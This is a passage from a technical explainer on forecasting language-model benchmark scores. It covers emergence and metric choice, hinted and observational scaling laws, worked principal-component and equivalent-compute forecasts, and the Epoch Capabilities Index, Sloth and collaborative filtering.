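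Delphi's developers dealt with this by adding eleven outside models that already scored well on GSM8K to the loss-to-accuracy fit. When van Adrichem and colleagues did the same, the sigmoid fitted well, but extrapolating from the smaller runs misjudged the large model's loss. Because that model lies close to the steepest part of the sigmoid, the forecast of its score was still poor. A company training a model beyond the scale of any public one would have no such outside models to add.

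### Emergence and the choice of metric

Researchers call an ability emergent when small models show no sign of it and larger ones suddenly do well. Some of these jumps come from how the test is scored. Suppose a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a correct answer is p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%, so steady improvement on each token looks like a sudden jump on a plot of scores. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes some apparent emergence to metrics like this one and to tests with too few questions.

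A smoother metric removes this kind of jump but may not make the score more predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried one such metric, the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the ideal ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the others). On single questions, it correlated with compute about as weakly as the probability of the right answer did after the listed options' probabilities were rescaled to sum to 1. Both measures depend on how much probability the wrong options get. The pattern was similar across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

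The two-step method's loss-to-accuracy curve uses only the probability of the right answer, although accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. The curve works as long as those probabilities fall in a regular way as the probability of the right answer rises. This is more likely within one recipe than across several, but developers still have to check it on their own runs. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options as well.

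Some jumps in benchmark scores remain under any metric. Ruan and colleagues found that pooling many model families can help forecast these jumps, because it gives the forecaster more models near the point where scores begin to rise sharply.

### How often there is a trend to extend

Lourie and colleagues got their 39% from 46 tasks in an earlier study. Scores on 18 of the tasks improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

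Lourie and colleagues sorted the tasks by the shape of their curves and did not measure how far forecasts missed on larger models. Their figure is therefore not a success rate for forecasts, though it is often read as one. They also counted sudden jumps as irregular, although a sigmoid can sometimes fit these if enough models lie beyond the bend. A curve that is smooth among small models can still bend at larger scales.

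Their results on validation data, the text on which researchers measure the loss, are harder to dismiss. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, both large text collections. When they measured the loss on C4 text, the two groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models scored much higher at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, which group scored higher at the same loss depended on the validation text. A likely reason is that C4 contains little code, so models trained on it have a high loss on code even when they are good at ordinary language.

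A developer that keeps one data mixture and measures the loss on the benchmark's own answers mostly avoids this problem, but changes in the experimental set-up can still affect its forecasts. Lourie and colleagues looked at ten tasks that two studies shared. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. BoolQ showed no trend in one study, apparently because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss.

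The successful forecasts are easier to reconcile with these findings given what the researchers excluded. BoolQ and CommonsenseQA were among the five tasks that Chen and colleagues dropped. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest HumanEval problems, and the Apple researchers discarded runs near chance. A developer can likewise forecast only the tasks that already show a trend in its own runs, but this may exclude the tasks it most wants to know about.

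### Getting a trend from models that fail

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* uses expert solutions to look for a better predictor than loss. The model reads each solution once, and the software records how well the model predicted each token, for example whether the expert's next token was among its top five guesses. Some versions of the metric give more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model is unsure. Forecasts made this way from early snapshots of a training run, over an 18-fold range of compute, had roughly half the error of existing methods. The forecaster must still convert the metric into accuracy, so snapshots that all score near zero would presumably cause the same problem as before.

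Hinted scaling laws, the method of van Adrichem and colleagues, avoid that conversion because they measure accuracy throughout, on progressively easier versions of the benchmark. Besides hiding words of a worked solution, the researchers tried showing only the first part of it. In the version with a stronger model, the teacher, the help comes in just before the choice of each token. At that point a language model gives every candidate a raw score, and the software combines the two models' scores:

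combined score = model's score + H × teacher's score

At H = 0 the small model works alone, and the teacher takes over as H grows. For the Delphi models, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the worked solution in its prompt.

Two models that both score zero on the ordinary test may need different amounts of help to reach 20%, and the one that needs less is closer to solving problems alone. The joint formula given earlier, with β1 × log10 C + β2 × H inside the sigmoid, treats help as a substitute for compute. One unit of help raises accuracy as much as multiplying compute by 10^(β2/β1). If β1 were 2 and β2 were 6, for instance, that would be a thousandfold increase in compute.

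The help has to depend on what the model can do. Van Adrichem and colleagues considered giving the model the correct answer with probability H. Accuracy then becomes H + (1 − H) × unaided accuracy, which equals H for every model that scores zero unaided, so these models are indistinguishable at every level of help. They proved that hints of this kind give no forecasting method any extra information.

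The GSM8K forecast that used runs of at most 10^20 FLOP to predict the score of a 10^23 FLOP run, and came within 3 points, relied on the teacher. The researchers repeated the forecast with nine different sets of small models. When the fit used only models with up to 0.03% of the target's compute, the average error was 3.3 points and the largest was 6.6. This accuracy required training most of the small models three times from different random starting points and averaging the results. With one run at each size, the average error was 10.2 points. Written hints worked less well on the weakest models. Even when given the whole solution, Delphi models below 10^22 FLOP scored at most 12%.

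The other tests used four families of released, post-trained models: Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3. They covered 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. These forecasts used parameter counts instead of compute and averaged the results from the two kinds of written hint. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted a score close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points. Hints gave the better forecast for the largest model in 17 of 19 comparisons. They cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3, partly because the ordinary sigmoid sometimes failed badly, as it did on Qwen2.5. The main comparison included only families in which some models scored zero without hints and others did not, which is the situation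 hints are meant for.

The worked solutions behind the written hints must leave out the final answer so that the model can't copy it. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, van Adrichem and colleagues had stronger AI models write the solutions, but human experts would have to write them for problems that no existing model can solve. The teacher method needs a stronger model with the same tokenizer, which few released families have. Delphi is the only one of the five families designed as a series with a single recipe, so part of the error on the others may come from differences in how their members were trained. All three benchmarks ask for a single final answer. For longer agentic tasks, the researchers suggest that a hint could replay part of a successful attempt and let the model finish it, but they have not tested this.

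## Fitting an observational scaling law across model families

A single released family has too few models for an outsider to make a reliable forecast. But hundreds of models have been released, and many have scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues use those scores in place of compute. Their **observational scaling law**, fitted to existing models from many families, predicts a model's score on one test from its scores on several others.

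The method depends on Ruan and colleagues' assumption that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into capability. This would explain why models such as BLOOM and Qwen1.5-14B can score so differently after similar amounts of compute. If it holds, two models with the same capabilities should get the same score on a new test, whoever trained them and however much compute it took, so one curve from capability to score works for every family.

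In symbols, for a model in family f:

S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

ln(odds of a correct answer) = β·S + α

S is a short list of numbers describing the model's capabilities. θ and ν in the first equation differ by family, while β and α in the second are the same for all families. Because θ_f is a list with one entry per capability, a family trained mostly on code can gain more in programming than in general knowledge. Sharing β and α therefore allows families to have different strengths, and only assumes that models with the same capabilities get the same score, whatever their family.

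### The procedure

1. Build a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Fill any gaps in the table.
3. Reduce each model's benchmark scores to three capability numbers, S.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve from S to the score on the target test.
5. If a compute scale is useful, convert the result to equivalent compute.

For the first step, Ruan and colleagues collected 77 base models from 21 families. They used eight benchmarks: MMLU, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, GSM8K, HumanEval, Winogrande (deciding which noun a sentence refers to), XWinograd (similar puzzles in several languages) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Less than 1% of the scores were missing. To fill a gap, the software starts with the benchmark's average, then repeatedly re-estimates the value from the model's other scores until it settles.

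The third step uses principal component analysis. After subtracting each benchmark's average, the forecaster finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. This is the first **principal component**, or PC-1. PC-2 is the weighted sum that captures most of the variation left over, and PC-3 comes next in the same way. Ruan and colleagues found these weights:

| Benchmark | PC-1 | PC-2 | PC-3 |
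|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.45 | 0.12 | −0.32 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.34 | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| HellaSwag | 0.38 | −0.62 | 0.10 |
| Winogrande | 0.24 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.08 | 0.19 | −0.27 |
| GSM8K | 0.55 | 0.43 | −0.35 |
| XWinograd | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| HumanEval | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

All the PC-1 weights are positive, so PC-1 is roughly an overall score. PC-2, which Ruan and colleagues call "reasoning", has its largest weight on HellaSwag, and that weight is negative. It is closer to a measure of how much better a model is at mathematics and code than you would expect from its common sense. PC-3 is mostly programming. The analysis doesn't rescale the benchmarks, so the sizes of the weights also depend on how widely each benchmark's scores are spread. TruthfulQA scores only run from about 32% to 60%, which helps explain the benchmark's small weight in PC-1.

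For the fourth step, Ruan and colleagues write the curve in terms of the error rate E, which is 1 minus the accuracy:

E = h × sigmoid(β·S + α)

Here β·S means β1 × PC-1 + β2 × PC-2 + β3 × PC-3. The same curve for accuracy, with the signs of β and α reversed, is

accuracy = (1 − h) + h × sigmoid(β·S + α)

The floor is therefore 1 − h. They restrict h to between 0.8 and 1, and in most of their fits h was 1, so the floor was 0. The ceiling is always 100%.

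Each PC is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so β·S is one too. The rule adds a constant to that sum and applies the sigmoid. Fitting three PC weights, instead of fitting the eight benchmark weights directly, leaves less room to fit noise.

### Evidence that a few numbers are enough

PC-1 accounts for nearly 80% of the variation in the table, and the three PCs together account for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues got a similar result for post-trained models, where three PCs account for 98.6%. This is good evidence that the eight benchmarks overlap heavily, but weaker evidence about tests of other skills, since most of the eight have short questions and short answers.

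Within a family, PC-1 rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. R², the share of variation the line accounts for, was above 0.9 in all twelve families for which Ruan and colleagues show the fit. This is weak evidence for Llama-2, which has only three models, because almost any three steadily rising points lie close to a line. The eight Pythia models and eight OPT models, with R² of 0.99 and 0.98, are better evidence. PC-1 also follows compute more closely than some single benchmarks do. The average R² within families is 0.97 for PC-1, against 0.71 for MMLU and 0.82 for GSM8K, on which many small models score near the floor.

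The slope of the line differs a lot between families. Ten times the compute adds 0.52 to PC-1 in Llama-2, 0.43 in Qwen1.5 and only 0.13 in OPT, an older family from Meta. Some of this variation is a real difference in recipes, but some probably comes from the benchmarks. Every OPT model scores close to chance on MMLU, so extra compute adds almost nothing to that part of PC-1, whereas Llama-2's MMLU score rises from 44% to 70%.

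The other two PCs change less consistently with compute. As compute increases, PC-2 moves in opposite directions in Llama-2 and Pythia, and neither PC-2 nor PC-3 changes much in Falcon or Qwen1.5. This makes it harder to forecast all three PCs for a planned model, but doesn't worsen forecasts for a model already scored on the eight tests.

### A worked forecast for Llama-2 70B

Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas, so anyone can work out a forecast by hand. One of them predicts accuracy on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt contains eight worked solutions, which encourages the model to write out its own steps before answering. They left GSM8K out of the inputs for this task, so there are seven scores instead of eight. For Llama-2 70B:

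| Benchmark | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6983 | 5.03 | 3.51 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.6732 | 2.04 | 1.37 |
| HellaSwag | 0.8733 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Winogrande | 0.8374 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.4492 | 1.75 | 0.79 |
| XWinograd | 0.8245 | −2.39 | −1.97 |
| HumanEval | 0.2988 | 2.58 | 0.77 |
| Constant | | | −4.77 |

The unrounded values in the last column add up to 0.42, and sigmoid(0.42) is 0.60, so the forecast is that Llama-2 70B will solve about 60% of the problems. Touvron and colleagues reported 56.8% with eight examples in the prompt, a residual of −3.5 points. They ran their own evaluation, so differences in the prompt could account for part of the gap.

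This is an out-of-sample forecast, because the formula was fitted to models with no more training compute than Llama-2 7B. But it predicts the 70B model's score from seven of that model's other test results, so the method works only after a model has been trained and tested. Ruan and colleagues revised their paper in July 2024 to make clear that the inputs are benchmark scores, not training compute.

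A developer could still make a forecast before training if it knows how its family's capabilities grow with compute. Suppose only the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2 existed. Their benchmark scores give totals of −1.64 and −1.01 in the same formula. A straight line through these totals, plotted against log compute, reaches 0.72 at the 70B model's compute, which gives a forecast of 67%. The residual grows in size from −3.5 points to about −10 because the forecast now also depends on a trend drawn through two models.

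### Equivalent compute

A total of 0.42 means little by itself, so Ruan and colleagues convert it to **equivalent compute**, the training compute that a reference family would need to match the model. They chose Llama-2 as the reference family. For each target test, they compute the totals of the three Llama-2 models and fit a straight line to them:

total = w × log10(C/10^21) + b

For GSM8K with chain of thought, w is 2.04 and b is −5.53. To find a model's equivalent compute, solve the equation for C. For Llama-2 70B,

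log10(C/10^21) = (0.42 + 5.53)/2.04 = 2.92

which gives about 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The model's actual training compute was 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The close match is not evidence for the method, because the 70B model is one of the three points that determine the line.

Equivalent compute is more informative for models outside the reference family:

| Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Forecast GSM8K accuracy | Equivalent compute (FLOP) |
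|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 176B | 3.9 × 10^23 | 0.09 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 3.4 × 10^23 | 0.64 | 9.8 × 10^23 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 5.1 × 10^23 | 0.44 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

BLOOM and Qwen1.5-14B differ by a factor of 26 in equivalent compute, although BLOOM used slightly more actual compute.

A model's equivalent compute depends on the target test, because each test's formula weights the benchmarks differently. For example, the formula for BIG-Bench Hard (a hard subset of BIG-Bench) with chain-of-thought prompting gives HumanEval more than twice as much weight as the GSM8K formula does. CodeLlama 34B, a version of Llama-2 with extra training on code, therefore has an equivalent compute of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for BIG-Bench Hard, nearly four times its value for GSM8K. Neither figure should be quoted as the model's general efficiency.

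A chart of accuracy against "Llama-2-equivalent FLOP" can be misread as a forecast from compute. Its points lie much closer to the curve than they would on a chart of accuracy against actual compute, because the horizontal values are calculated using each model's benchmark results.

### Results on the stronger models

Ruan and colleagues fitted the rule to the 47 weaker models and tested it on the 30 stronger ones. Four of the target tasks came from BIG-Bench, and earlier researchers had described them as emergent. The other three used GSM8K with different prompting. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points for the stronger models, converted from their mean squared errors.

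| Target | Training compute | 1 PC | 3 PCs | 4 PCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11.4 | 15.8 | 5.1 | 12.2 |
| Questions in Persian | 9.7 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 27.4 | 60.0 | 13.0 | 21.9 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 33.2 | 25.5 | 11.0 | 17.6 |
| GSM8K, plain examples | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 19.2 | 14.5 | 6.9 | 16.7 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought and voting | 19.5 | 15.5 | 7.5 | 16.1 |

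With three PCs, the error was less than half that of the compute forecast on every task. One PC was often not enough, and on 3-digit subtraction its forecast was far worse than the compute forecast. A fourth PC made every forecast worse. On GSM8K with chain of thought, for example, four PCs fitted the weaker models more closely than three but more than doubled the error on the stronger ones, which is typical of overfitting.

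Ruan and colleagues chose three PCs partly because they account for 97% of the variation and partly because three gave the best performance in most of their experiments. Because the choice depended partly on these results, the errors in the three-PC column are probably a little lower than a forecaster should expect on a new task. Their preregistered test on later models avoids this problem.

Word unscrambling shows how the method can forecast an apparent jump. The fitted curve gives a score of 9% for a model equivalent to Llama-2 7B and 43% for one equivalent to Llama-2 70B. Many of the 47 weaker models score slightly above zero, which shows how fast the curve is starting to rise. With only three models from one family, the increase could look like a sudden new ability. Ruan and colleagues also tried extrapolating from compute within a single family, using Qwen1.5 and OPT. Each family gave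 an accurate forecast on one task and failed on another.

The arithmetic results depend on the compute cutoff for models used in the fit. Ruan and colleagues lowered it to a quarter of its usual value because many of the weaker models were already close to perfect at arithmetic at the usual cutoff. They also removed GSM8K from the inputs. They report that PCs still predict better than compute at the usual cutoff, but this is true of only three of the four arithmetic tasks they show. On 3-digit subtraction, the error was 5.3 points using compute and 17.6 using the PCs.

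They also varied the cutoff so that the test set ranged from 60% to 5% of the models. Averaged over these cutoffs, three PCs had a lower error than compute in seven of eight set-ups, though one of the seven differences was tiny. The exception was the Persian task. Few of the weaker models score above chance on it, so a strict cutoff leaves very little to fit.

The method did badly on a task of transcribing words with the International Phonetic Alphabet. Its error was 31 points on a normalized scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65 points for the compute forecast. Ruan and colleagues call the method's forecast of when the ability appears reasonable, which seems generous. They suggest that the eight benchmarks may not cover the skill. This is a general weakness of the method, because no weighting of the input benchmarks will predict a test that depends on something none of them measures.

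Compute alone already gave reasonable forecasts of the average BIG-Bench Hard score. The PCs mainly improved forecasts for unusual models, such as the Phi family.

### Forecasting the gain from a better prompt

The same approach can forecast how much a prompting technique will help stronger models. Ruan and colleagues fit one curve to scores without the technique and another to scores with it, and take the difference. On GSM8K, the curves give these accuracies:

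| Prompting | Equivalent to Llama-2 7B | Equivalent to Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain examples | 6% | 17% |
| Chain of thought | 17% | 61% |

The predicted gain from chain of thought is 10 points for the smaller model and 44 for the larger. A researcher who tried the technique only on small models would greatly underestimate its value for larger ones.

Self-consistency, the voting method in the earlier table, adds much less. The model writes five solutions with some randomness, and the software takes the most common answer. Its predicted gain over one randomly sampled solution grows from about 4 points to 12 across the same range. These were simple techniques from 2022. Ruan and colleagues left fine-tuning and using more computation at answer time to future work.

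### Forecasting agents from ordinary benchmarks

An agent benchmark tests whether a model can complete a task over many steps, for example by using software. Ruan and colleagues used the overall scores from two such benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. The scores came from post-trained models, several of them proprietary.

The forecasts had an error of 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6.0 points on AgentBoard. Ruan and colleagues describe the method as predicting GPT-4's performance "precisely", but the test sets contained only two models for AgentBench and one for AgentBoard. That is too few to confirm the claim or to show whether two PCs or three work better. Using two PCs instead of three reduced the error on AgentBoard to 3.6 points and made little difference on AgentBench.

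In a harder version of the AgentBench test, with the top 20% of models held out, the forecasts were somewhat too low but followed the general trend. The benchmark scores used as inputs may also not be comparable. Most of the proprietary models' scores came from the developers' own papers and documentation, while the open models' scores came mainly from standardized tests. Developers may use prompts that raise their models' scores, and under the rule the difference would count as extra capability.

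HumanEval has the largest weight in both formulas, 2.63 for AgentBench and 3.36 for AgentBoard. MMLU has the second-largest weight for AgentBench, 2.34, but its weight for AgentBoard is −0.10. Programming ability plausibly matters for agents, since many of these tasks involve writing commands. The difference between the two MMLU weights is a reason not to infer much more from the weights.

### Negative weights

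The GSM8K formula gives XWinograd a weight of −2.39. If Llama-2 70B had scored 10 points higher on XWinograd and the same on everything else, its forecast GSM8K score would have dropped from 60% to 54%. The weight is negative because the benchmarks overlap so much, not because getting better at language puzzles makes a model worse at arithmetic. Strong models do well on nearly every benchmark, so the fit relies on the remaining differences between their scores. Among models with equal MMLU and HumanEval scores, those unusually good at XWinograd may have learned more from general text and less from mathematics.

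A forecast can be accurate even if its weights make no causal sense, provided the new model has the usual pattern of strengths. An unusual pattern is more likely to produce a bad forecast when the weights are large. In the formula for 3-digit subtraction, XWinograd has a weight of +34.27, while Winogrande, a very similar test, has a weight of −7.96. One extra point on XWinograd, which could easily be sampling noise, raises a forecast of 50% to 58%.

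The weights are also unstable. For GSM8K with chain of thought, XWinograd has a weight of +0.89 in a chart in the same paper by Ruan and colleagues, but −2.39 in the published formula. They use the chart to argue that general knowledge and programming ability determine how much a model gains from chain of thought. MMLU and HumanEval have large positive weights in both versions, so their argument may be right, but the smaller weights are not reliable enough to interpret.

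Ruan and colleagues also tried a method that forces every benchmark to count positively toward each component. The resulting components were easier to interpret, but they overlapped and had no natural order of importance, so it was less clear how many to keep.

Faults in benchmark scores also affect any rule built on them. If a developer trains on questions from MMLU, the higher MMLU score will raise the GSM8K forecast too, because the input to the sigmoid rises by 5.03 times the MMLU increase. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't account for such contamination.

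### Choosing 8 to 20 models

Published scores on the standard benchmarks are free, but anyone who writes a new test has to run it on every model used in the fit. Running 47 models can be expensive, so Ruan and colleagues looked for a small set that would give nearly the same forecasts.

They used a criterion from the statistics of experimental design called V-optimality. For a candidate set M, they calculate

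Tr(SᵀS (S_MᵀS_M)^(−1))

S is the table of PC values for all the models, S_M is the same table for only the chosen models M, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The result is proportional to the expected forecast error over all the models when the rule is fitted only to M. With a single PC, the result is the sum of the squared PC values over all the models divided by the same sum over the chosen ones. Choosing models far from the average makes this ratio smaller, just as two distant points determine a line better than two close together. With three PCs, the chosen models have to be spread out in all three directions.

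The calculation doesn't use scores on the new test, so the forecaster can choose the models before running anything. Ruan and colleagues included or excluded whole families, which leaves about two million combinations of 21 families, few enough to check them all. Their recommended sets always include Llama-2:

| Number of models | Families |
|---|---|
| 8 | Llama-2, Mixtral, Phi, MPT |
| 12 | Llama-2, Llama-3, DeepSeek-Coder, Falcon |
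| 20 | Llama-2, Mixtral, Qwen, DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama, MPT, Falcon |

The 12-model set includes strong general models (Llama-3), weaker ones (Falcon) and programming specialists (DeepSeek-Coder). Twelve general models might cover the same range of PC-1 but would give little information about PC-3.

To test the criterion, they used it to choose subsets of the 47 weaker models, then forecast GSM8K scores for the stronger ones. As the subsets grew, the error fell quickly toward that of the full set, and the fitted curves changed little beyond eight models. With 12 models, the chain-of-thought curve gives 61% for a model equivalent to Llama-2 70B, the same as the curve from all 47. Randomly chosen subsets gave much worse forecasts, even with 20 models.

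All of these tests used GSM8K, so 12 models may not be enough for a task that depends on a different mix of skills. The recommended models also date from 2024 or earlier, and many would score near zero on a difficult new benchmark. A forecaster would then have to repeat the selection with newer families, which the published code allows.

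## Condensing many benchmarks into one or several capability scores

Principal component analysis requires a nearly complete table of scores for every model on every benchmark. Ruan and colleagues had one because they used eight standard benchmarks. A table covering several years of models is mostly empty, because developers stop running old benchmarks once their models get near-perfect scores, and old models would score zero on the new ones. Averaging each model's available scores doesn't help, because it favours models tested on easy benchmarks.

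Exam boards face the same problem when students sit different papers. They use **item response models**, which estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to whole benchmarks:

score = sigmoid(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope α, which sets how fast scores rise around that point.

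Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once by least squares, with a small penalty on large values. They had scores for 1,324 of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs, about a fifth. The fit works because benchmarks have models in common. If some models have scores on both an old benchmark and a new one, those scores show how much harder the new one is, so models with a score on only one of the two can still be compared. They dropped any model with three scores or fewer.

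Many capability scales fit the benchmark scores equally well. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of Winogrande to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65.

### From a capability to a forecast

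Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected scores on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4 on a scale where GPT-5 is at 150.

| Capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Suppose a new model has scored 55% on WeirdML and has not taken ARC-AGI. The forecast takes three steps:

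1. Take the logit of the known score: ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20.
2. Divide by WeirdML's slope to get the distance from its difficulty: 0.20/0.08 = 2.5, so the capability is 147.9.
3. Put that capability into ARC-AGI's curve: sigmoid(0.21 × 2.5) = 0.63.

The forecast is 63%. If the model had scored 58% on WeirdML, its capability would be 149.4 and the forecast would be 70%, so a 3-point difference on the shallow benchmark becomes a 7-point difference on the steep one. A real capability estimate uses several scores, which reduces this sensitivity.

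Neither benchmark distinguishes well between the most capable current models. Claude Fable 5.2 reached a capability score of 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At that score, the formula gives 91% on WeirdML and 99.8% on ARC-AGI, and a model 10 points stronger would score almost the same on ARC-AGI.

In ten-fold cross-validation, which predicts each tenth of the scores from a fit to the rest, Ho and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.0098, or an RMSE of about 10 percentage points. Replacing the sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% gave almost the same error. This test is easier than forecasting the scores of a model that doesn't exist yet, because it fills gaps in an existing table and the fit can use scores from later models.

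In a second test, Ho and colleagues used the capability score to predict a model's time horizon, which was not in the table. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models with both figures, and the line explained 85% of the variation in the rest. When they used single benchmarks instead of the capability score, the median variation explained was 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

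The method is weakest on new and difficult benchmarks, where nearly every model scores close to zero. Ho and colleagues think the fit then overestimates these benchmarks' difficulty, which would make forecasts of stronger models' scores too low.

### Building the Epoch Capabilities Index

The **Epoch Capabilities Index** (ECI) is a continuously updated version of this model. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it covers 59 benchmarks and gives values for 264 models, all released in 2023 or later. The benchmark scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and, for older benchmarks, developers' reports.

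Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that guessing counts as 0 and, where it knows the share of faulty questions, the best attainable score counts as 1. A forecaster has to reverse this rescaling to get a predicted benchmark score. On a four-option test, an expected value of 0.6 means 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 70% of questions right. If a model was tested on a benchmark at several settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, Epoch AI uses only the highest score in the fit. Forecasts based on the ECI therefore apply to a model's best setting, and scores at cheaper settings should be lower.

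A model needs at least four rescaled scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to enter the index, because scores near the extremes provide little information about capability. If a model qualifies, the index keeps all of its scores, including those near the extremes.

Since November 2026 Epoch AI has fitted the index with a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch AI made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less weight. The noise formula doesn't work for a score of exactly 1, so Epoch AI replaces perfect scores with 0.999. Within two weeks, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected to the dependence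 on that choice. The choice could matter because, on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 0.999 corresponds to a capability 33 points above the difficulty, while a score of 0.99 corresponds to one only 22 points above.

The last step puts the results on a convenient scale by fixing two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet)/(C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

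### What refitting does to old forecasts

Epoch AI refits all its estimates together when new results arrive, so a model's ECI can change even if nobody has tested it again. Suppose, for illustration, that the raw capabilities are 1.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.6 for GPT-5 and 3.0 for a newer model. The newer model's ECI is 130 + 20 × 1.2/0.8 = 160. If new benchmarks then raise the estimate for GPT-5 to 2.7 and leave the other two unchanged, the newer model's ECI drops to 130 + 20 × 1.2/0.9 ≈ 156.7. Epoch AI describes the usual shifts as slight, but it also says it may revisit the two anchors.

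A drop of 3.3 points would be about three months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for leading reasoning models. A forecast such as "the best model will reach 165 next summer" is therefore ambiguous unless it names a version of the index. Scoring it later requires either using the saved difficulties and slopes to place the new model on the old scale, or refitting the index and redoing the forecast. Forecasts stated as benchmark scores are safer because stretching the scale changes capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, which leaves the predicted percentages the same.

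Refitting can also leak later information into a backtest. Today's ECI for a 2024 model depends on benchmark difficulties that Epoch AI estimated partly from 2026 models. A fair test of a 2024 forecast needs an index fitted only to scores available then.

### Sloth and collaborative filtering

The item response formula has no place for training compute or model family. That avoids assumptions about how models improve, but it also means the formula can't forecast a model with no scores at all. Sloth, a method that Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts this information back. It describes each model by a few skills and calculates each skill from the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D:

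skill = a_f + b1 × log N + b2 × log D + b3 × log N × log D

Each family has its own starting level a_f for each skill, which is the family's efficiency. The three b values are the same for all families. The score on each benchmark is a sigmoid of a weighted sum of the skills, with a floor for guessing.

In Ruan and colleagues' version, each family also has its own slope, so a forecaster needs scores from at least two of the family's models to extend the trend. Sloth shares slopes across families, so one model can be enough. For example, suppose there is a single skill and the shared b values imply that the planned larger model gains 1 on the logit scale. If a family's small model scores 27%, a logit of −1, the larger one should reach 50%. In a more efficient family whose small model scores 50%, the larger one should reach 73%. Sloth also uses N and D as separate inputs, so its forecasts can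 differ between a small overtrained model and a large one with the same compute.

The drawback is that Sloth assumes every model family gains equally from scale. Llama-2 and OPT have different PC-1 slopes, which seems to contradict this assumption, though Sloth's floor can account for the part of the difference that comes from OPT's chance-level scores. Any real difference in slope would still cause forecast error, which would grow with the difference in scale between the small model and the large one.

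**Collaborative filtering** is a more general way to fill a sparse table. Streaming services use it to predict how a viewer will rate a film from other people's ratings, and it can predict a model's benchmark score from the other scores in the table in the same way. The method gives each model and each benchmark a short list of hidden numbers. To predict a score, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. It adjusts the hidden numbers until the predictions match the known scores, then uses them to fill the gaps. For example, a model with hidden numbers (0.8, 0.3) and a benchmark with (0.5, 0.2) give a forecast of 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46, or 46%.

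The item response formula is nearly a special case of collaborative filtering. Inside its sigmoid, α × (C − D) equals α × C − α × D, which is a hidden number for the model (C) times one for the benchmark (α), plus a constant for the benchmark. Collaborative filtering allows more hidden numbers, so it can represent a model that is strong at code and weak at vision, but estimating each extra number requires more scores. It can't predict scores on a benchmark that no model has been tested on. Its predictions can also be wrong if the missing scores aren't missing at random, for instance because developers publish only their better results.

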